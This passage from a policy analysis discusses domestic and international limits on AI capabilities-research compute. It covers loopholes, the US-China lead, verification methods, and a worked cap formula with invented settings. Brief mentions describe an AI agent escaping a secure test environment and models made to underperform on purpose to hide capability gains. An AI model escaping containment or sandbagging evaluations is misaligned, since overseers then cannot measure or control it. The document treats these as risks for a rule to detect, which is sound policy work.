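Small developers are the closest equivalent of the foreign branches. If a cap on research compute applied only to companies with more than 100,000 chips (an invented threshold), a company with 90,000 could hire frustrated researchers from its larger rivals and continue their work. This would matter little at first. Suppose the large companies cut their research from 100 units of compute to 50, and all the small ones together use 10. The small companies would have to nearly triple their research to offset a third of the cut.

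But they might manage it, because the cap would leave large companies with spare chips to rent out. A rule could prevent this by counting research on rented chips towards the cap of the company that owns them. It could also treat companies with common owners as one, so that a company couldn't avoid the threshold by splitting up.

Companies could also move research abroad. They wouldn't need to move their staff, because researchers can use a distant data centre over the internet. The White House says Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, which IFP describes as the best Chinese model at the time of its report, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand that it rented through a cloud service. Renting the chips was legal, although exporting the same chips to China was not. A limit on American data centres would leave a similar gap unless it also covered the data centres that American companies use overseas.

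Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, restrict how long a wait one country can usefully impose. IFP estimates that they are about eight months behind the best models. Under the AI Futures Project's nine-month age rule, American researchers would therefore be working with slightly weaker models than anyone could download, and a developer outside the limit could gain an advantage just by using open models. Even under a 60-day wait, if a company released its model before the wait ended, a foreign laboratory could start using it for research before the company was allowed to.

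Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, lets a rival acquire some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the evidence on how much this helps. When researchers distilled DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, into a slightly smaller one, the student scored 73% on a mathematics contest, compared with the teacher's 80%. A student with about a twentieth as many parameters scored only 29%. Epoch tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation makes a developer's compute go several times further, but less than ten times.

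A rival therefore needs a lot of its own compute to benefit fully, and it also needs access to the stronger model. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

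### How far behind is China?

IFP puts the American lead at about eight months, and the AI Futures Project at four to eight. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every four to seven months, an eight-month lead means the best American models can handle tasks two to four times as long. These estimates probably understate the lead in ordinary use, because distilled models often do better on popular benchmarks than on other work. They could also miss unreleased models in either country.

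The American lead looked fairly stable in April, when Epoch AI found that Chinese models had not fallen much further behind on its capabilities index. Epoch thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years and might widen, because American companies were building far larger data centres. Tang Jie, the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, has also said that the gap may be growing.

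American developers have about ten times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to IFP. The gap could be much larger, since the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. IFP attributes the narrower gap to approved chip sales, smuggling, foreign factories that make chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud rentals. PBS News reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December that he now believes computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled.

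### Can one country pace alone?

Opponents of a unilateral limit argue that it would give this lead away. Chinese developers would keep working, and the United States would lose influence over the technology without reducing the danger from it. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, a delay of a few months could also become a permanent disadvantage.

The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have less to distil or steal. It estimates that if the United States stopped completely, China would need about a year to catch up. It adds that the United States could speed up again if it was about to lose its lead.

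The disagreement depends largely on how fast China would move without new American models to learn from. Suppose the American lead is eight months. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, they would catch up in eight months if American development halted, and in 16 if a rule halved its speed. If they instead needed a year to catch up after a halt, their pace would have fallen by a third, and catching up under the half-speed rule would take four years. Four years is too optimistic, because China would still have some new American models to copy under that rule, but 16 months is probably too pessimistic, for the reason the AI Futures Project gives. Nobody has measured the true figure, and the group favours pacing, so its estimate is not from a neutral source.

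Speeding up again may also be harder than the group suggests. American officials would have to notice that China was close, possibly from evidence about secret models, and new training runs would then take months. Officials would need to keep a margin for these delays, which would leave less of the lead to use for safety.

Security could matter more than either country's speed. The AI Futures Project points out that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government. If they raced to build a much stronger model, China might steal it soon afterwards, and the American lead would disappear. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when the lead matters most. This is a good argument for pacing only if companies use the time to improve security.

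Amodei wants the United States to protect its lead with export controls and use part of that lead to slow development at home, while seeking to coordinate with China on safety. His company, Anthropic, has argued for the controls for some time. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. The controls also benefit Anthropic commercially because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

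IFP estimates that stricter controls could increase the compute advantage to well over 100 times and add several months to the lead. The American industry, which has an interest in the answer, estimates that stopping distillation might add another seven months. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

Lifland considers even that too short. Amodei writes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small", but Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower development, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align a superintelligent system with high confidence. Slowing for that long would probably require international coordination. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed, development would resume as slowly as the lead allowed.

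The two positions imply different goals for a domestic limit. A year would be useful for repairing software, securing models and testing how to enforce a cap, and one country can plausibly gain that much time alone. Anyone who thinks alignment needs a decade has to treat the domestic limit as a step towards a treaty, and judge it by whether it makes one more likely. The limit might encourage China to adopt similar rules, but it might also let Chinese leaders catch up without making concessions.

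### What an AI version of reciprocity would need

An agreement on AI could borrow some features of bank reciprocity, but the two differ in important ways:

| What countries need | Banks | AI |
|---|---|---|
| A common unit | Risk-weighted assets | Compute, converted to one standard chip |
| A rule for whose limit applies | The country where the final risk lies | Not settled |
| A way to check | Audited accounts and published loan locations | Technology that is still immature |
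| Pressure on countries that refuse | Weak | Loss of access to chips |

Each country can choose its own bank buffer because credit booms differ and most of the losses from a local boom fall locally. An escaped AI model, however, could do harm anywhere, so a country with a loose limit would keep the profits from faster development while sharing the danger with everyone else. An AI agreement would therefore need a common minimum level of strictness, which each country could exceed.

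It would also have to decide which country is responsible for a training run. Companies would avoid a rule based on the data centre's location by renting chips in lenient countries, and a rule based on the developer's nationality by setting up new companies there. The safest approach would be to apply the stricter of the two countries' limits, and to count whoever will control the finished model as the developer, even if a subsidiary trains it. Bank regulators similarly look past a borrower to the loan's guarantor.

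Checking compliance is the hardest part. An auditor inside an American company can read its records of what each chip is doing, but China would not let American auditors do that, nor would the United States allow Chinese auditors to. IFP describes several ways to check a rival's data centre without seeing its secrets. Meters could record how much power the machines draw, which gives clues about whether they are training a model or serving customers. Secure parts inside the chips could confirm how their owner was using them. Inspectors could rerun a small random sample of the work to check it against what the owner had declared. A trusted AI system could also read the confidential records, report only whether there had been a breach, and then have its memory wiped.

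None of these methods is ready, and by an optimistic count barely 50 people work on them. IFP recommends that the government and industry set up a consortium to develop them and build a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also proposes a contest in which each team receives a small cluster of chips and the teams make mock agreements about using them. Prizes would go to teams that cheated without being caught and to teams that proved another team had cheated. This would be a much better test than a laboratory demonstration, because the teams would have a reason to cheat, as both countries would under a real agreement.

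These methods work only in data centres that inspectors know about. If a country with a 15% cap on research compute hid chips equal to 5% of its declared total and used them all for research, it would exceed its limit by a third. IFP therefore wants intelligence agencies to look for undeclared data centres with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. Large sites are hard to hide because they use a lot of power, but many small ones would be harder to find.

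Weak verification also affects which limits countries can agree on. A country can more easily confirm that a rival has stopped all large training runs than that it has cut research from 20% of its compute to 15%. IFP warns that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes something close to a pause. Its draft treaty, for a coalition led by the United States and China, would restrict the scale of training and ban research that advances towards superintelligence, but people could still use today's safe applications. It would also ban research that made the treaty harder to verify, which might include ways to train a large model across many small, scattered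 sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. A long halt would also leave a growing stock of idle or redirected chips, and the AI Futures Project warns that a very fast race could follow if the agreement collapsed.

Withholding advanced chips is the most plausible sanction. Few countries can make them, so the United States and its allies could sell them to countries that accepted the common limit and inspections, and refuse them to the rest. IFP supports a bill that would require chips to include technology that verifies their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect and sales to trusted countries safer. Restricting sales could work well with a country like Thailand, which hosts data centres but depends on imported chips.

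Threatening to withhold new chips would work less well with China. It wouldn't affect the chips China already has, and the threat will weaken as China's own production improves. China also faces strict controls already, so the United States would probably have to offer to relax some of them in exchange for compliance, which would conflict with Amodei's plan. If the controls stay in place whatever China does, they preserve the American lead but give China no reason to accept a limit.

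IFP suggests starting smaller. The two governments opened a dialogue on AI risk in September and could use it to draft common guidelines for automated research and discuss which verification methods each would accept. They could also agree on how to count compute without committing to a limit.

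## How would one such rule behave, in numbers?

The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capabilities with something like Epoch AI's index and using the results to adjust how companies divide their compute. The example below turns that idea into a formula. Its settings are invented to show how such a rule would behave, and they are not recommendations.

Let r be the current growth rate of a capability index divided by a fixed benchmark rate. The cap on the share of a company's compute that it may spend on capabilities research depends on r:

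- If r is 1.25 or less, the cap is 50%.
- If r is between 1.25 and 2, the cap is 50% − 35% × (r − 1.25) / 0.75.
- If r is 2 or more, the cap is 15%.

The 15% comes from Dean and Larsen's proposal. The 50% matches an assumption in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint in which a company at full speed puts half its compute into capabilities research. Dean and Larsen's example company uses 66%, so a cap of 50% might restrict some companies from the first day.

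When r is 1.6, the cap is about 34%. If the reading is wrong by up to 0.3 in either direction, the cap could be anywhere from about 20% to 48%.

### What counts as normal progress?

Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year covers only the period since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Earlier models improved by 6 points a year. In April, Epoch AI had estimated that the rate rose from about 8 to 15 points a year. The later estimate left out models from before 2023 and separated models by type instead of by date. Epoch AI warned that several other curves fit the data well, so it could not determine a precise growth rate.

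With the example's benchmark of 14 points a year, today's pace gives an r of about 1 and a cap of 50%. With a benchmark of 6 points, the same pace gives an r of 2.3 and a cap of 15%. The authority would have to decide whether the pace since 2024 is acceptable, which the index doesn't measure.

Quarterly readings would be very noisy. In Epoch AI's data, the best score at the end of each quarter from December 2024 to June 2026 gives values for r of 0.56, 0.82, 0.71, 1.45, 0.99 and 1.12. The trend over that period was close to a straight line, but the fourth reading would have cut the cap to 41% for the first quarter of 2026. A rule that used growth over a full year would never have triggered a cut in that period.

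The uncertainty in the scores explains why. For recent leading models, Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about 3 points either way. If the errors in two scores are unrelated, the difference between the scores is uncertain by about 4.2 points either way. That is 0.3 times the benchmark for a year's growth, but 1.2 times the benchmark for a quarter's. The real uncertainty in the difference is probably smaller, because the models are scored on many of the same tests.

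The formula is also much more sensitive than the threshold that Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose for automated AI research in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. They looked for a threshold consistent with the existing policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and chose one that is met when a model speeds up progress to five times the trend rate for at least three months. On this benchmark, that would mean a gain of 17.5 points in a quarter, more than the index usually gains in a year.

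### Three cases over two years

Suppose the authority can get a usable reading every quarter, perhaps by combining several measures, and that each reading sets the cap for the next quarter. A fuller version of the rule has four additions:

- A standing limit keeps the cap at 40% or below, even when r is low.
- A dangerous finding, such as an agent breaking out of a secure test environment, cuts the cap to 15% at once. The cut lasts for one quarter, and for a second if a repeat test confirms the finding.
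- The cap can fall by any amount but rise by only 5 percentage points a quarter.
- A committee can override the cap if it publishes its reasons.

This example assumes that the pace of progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power of 0.5, close to the exponent of 0.45 in the formula Tadepalli used. A cap of 15% then makes progress 45% slower than a cap of 50%. The example also assumes that companies use everything the cap allows and don't catch up later, and that the authority corrects its readings for the slowdown its cap causes.

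In the first case, progress accelerates and testers make a dangerous finding in quarter 4. In the second, progress is normal, but companies have trained their models for the tests, so r is 1.9 for two quarters. The committee discovers this during quarter 3 and overrides the cap from quarter 4. The third case has the same acceleration and dangerous finding as the first, but the index doesn't show the acceleration. Caps are rounded percentages, and the last column gives the total rise in true capability, in index points.

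| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real acceleration: reading of r | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 if the cap stays at 50% |
| Cap, plain formula | 50 | 50 | 48 | 34 | 15 | 15 | 34 | 50 | 33 |
| Cap, fuller rule | 40 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 28 |
| False alarm: reading of r | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 28 if the cap stays at 50% |
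| Cap, plain formula | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Cap, fuller rule | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| Missed acceleration: reading of r | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40 if the cap stays at 50% |
| Cap, plain formula | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Cap, fuller rule | 40 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 29 |

The plain formula removes 7 or 8 of the 40 points in the real acceleration and none in the missed one. An acceleration could be missed if a company deliberately made its models underperform. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could often catch this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see what it can really do, and by having AI systems search the company's work for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

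### What each addition gains and costs

The standing limit delays progress more than any other addition. It slows progress by about 11% in every quarter, so companies lose two and a half months of progress over two years even if nothing goes wrong. The false alarm under the plain formula causes a slightly shorter delay, about 2.2 months. The standing limit does give some protection against an acceleration that nobody notices. If the third case had not included the dangerous finding, the limit would have held the gain to 36 points instead of 40. Because this benefit is modest, people who trust the tests to reveal danger in time could reasonably leave the standing limit out.

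The immediate trigger has a larger effect and a smaller downside. In the missed acceleration, it reduces the gain in quarter 4 from 6.3 points to 3.8. If the finding had been false and a repeat test had disproved it by the end of the quarter, the cut would have delayed progress by about a month. But the trigger's effect is temporary. The index still shows nothing unusual in the third case, so the cap starts rising in quarter 6, even though at an unchanged cap models would still be improving 1.6 times as fast as the benchmark. The committee would have to use its override to keep the limit tight.

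Slow loosening delays companies by about another month after the real acceleration, because the cap is 20% and then 25% when it could have been 34% and then 40%. Progress has returned to normal by quarter 7, but the cap doesn't get back to 40% until quarter 11. Companies would certainly complain about the four-quarter lag, but it gives safety researchers more time to study the models that arrived during the surge. A real rule should also require evidence that they used that time.

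In the false alarm, the override saves almost two months of progress. Without it, the cap would stay at 20% in quarter 4 and take another four quarters to return to 40%. If a company's total compute is constant, the plain formula would reduce its research compute over the two years by 15% compared with a steady 50% cap. The fuller rule would reduce it by 25%, with 20 points due to the standing limit and only 5 to the false alarm. Without the override, the reduction would be 37.5%.

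The override could also undo the rule. If the committee gave in to companies during the real acceleration and kept the cap at 40% in quarters 5 and 6, models would gain more than 4 extra points in those six months.

False alarms might be common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested a method for detecting accelerations on simulated benchmark scores. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months, but noisier data made detection much slower. When they simulated steady progress, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They conclude that it is useful for flagging cases to investigate but should not be treated as definitive, which is a good argument for an override.

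On real data, Ho and colleagues found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in 2024, just short of the doubling their method required. A rule with a single threshold at 2 would have done nothing, while the sloping formula would have set the cap at about 17%.

### When the cap hides the acceleration

The table depends on the authority correcting its readings for the effect of the cap. Without that correction, a successful cap would make progress look normal, and the formula would then remove the cap.

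Suppose companies improve their models at twice the benchmark rate under a 50% cap. The authority measures r at 2 and cuts the cap to 15%. Progress slows to 1.1 times the benchmark rate, so the authority restores the cap to 50% after the next reading. Progress then speeds up again, and the cap keeps switching between 15% and 50% every quarter. No company could plan around that, and models would still improve at twice the benchmark rate half the time.

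Slow loosening prevents the worst of these swings. The cap would rise gradually from 15% and then move between about 30% and 35%. But models would still improve about 1.6 times as fast as the benchmark, so the limit would be much weaker than its designers intended.

Correcting the readings works better, but the authority has to know how strongly compute affects progress. If it assumes that progress scales with the square root of compute, and compute matters more than that, it will mistake some of the limit's effect for a genuine slowdown and loosen the limit too early. In practice, the effect of a cut would also take time to show up in new models, which makes the correction harder.

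### Changing one choice at a time

The next table repeats the real acceleration with the plain formula and changes one setting in each row.

| Setting | Points gained in two years | Lowest cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cap stays at 50% | 40 | 50% |
| Plain formula as above | 33 | 15%, in Q5 and Q6 |
| Benchmark 25% higher (17.5 points a year) | 38 | 34%, in Q5 and Q6 |
| Benchmark 25% lower (10.5 points a year) | 28 | 15%, from Q4 to Q7 |
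| Benchmark is the average of the previous four quarters | 38 | 32%, in Q5 |
| Three quarters' delay instead of one | 36 | 15%, in Q7 and Q8 |
| Each reading averages the latest four quarters | 36 | 24%, in Q7 |

The level of the benchmark affects the gain more than any other setting does. Moving it by a quarter in either direction gives gains ranging from 28 to 38 points. A drawback of the lower benchmark is that the cap would be 46% even if progress never accelerated.

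A moving benchmark removes about two thirds of the formula's effect, because the boom soon becomes part of the trend. If progress reached twice its old pace in quarter 4 and stayed there, the cap would return to 50% by quarter 7.

A longer delay does damage that the totals partly hide. With a three-quarter delay, the cap is still 50% and 48% in the two fastest quarters, then falls to 15% in quarters 7 and 8, after progress has returned to normal. The authority would let models overshoot the level that worried it and also restrict research at the wrong time. The immediate trigger largely solves this if testers find the danger in quarter 4. In that case, the fuller rule with a three-quarter delay leaves the gain at about 27 or 28 points. If testers find nothing, the same delay raises the gain from 30 points to 33.

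Averaging readings over a year slows detection about as much as the longer delay does, but it would have avoided the false alarm in Epoch AI's real data. The choice therefore depends on whether slow detection or needless tightening does more harm.

It also matters whether the rule caps a share of compute or a fixed amount. If a company's total compute doubles every year, the strictest share would allow more research after eight quarters than the loosest share did at the start. Progress would still be slower than under a 50% cap, but as *Agreements Have a Clock* notes, a company that slows down reaches each later level of capability with more compute. A fixed amount equal to half the original total would shrink to 12.5% of the company's compute over the same two years, even with no acceleration. An authority that switched to fixed amounts would therefore need a completely different schedule.

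### Values to estimate before real use

An authority would need at least these estimates before it could replace the invented settings:

- The fastest pace at which safety work can keep up, which should determine the benchmark. The average pace of the past two years is only a convenient substitute.
- The effect of research compute on progress, including how much progress companies recover when the cap rises.
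- The usual error in the readings, and how often several measures are wrong at the same time.
- The full delay between a change in the pace and a change in what companies do.
- The share of compute each company now spends on capabilities research, measured under one definition.
- The reliability of the tests that would trigger an immediate cut.
- The harm from delaying useful models. In Gan's model, this determines whether extra safety compute should come only from customers or from capabilities research as well.

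An authority could get the compute shares from companies' disclosures within months, and small trial changes to the cap would show how quickly companies respond. Measuring the effect of compute on progress would take longer, because several generations of models would have to pass before anyone could separate the cap's effect from ordinary variation. The right benchmark is the hardest to estimate. The authority could begin with a provisional figure, but it would have to defend it as a judgement about acceptable risk.
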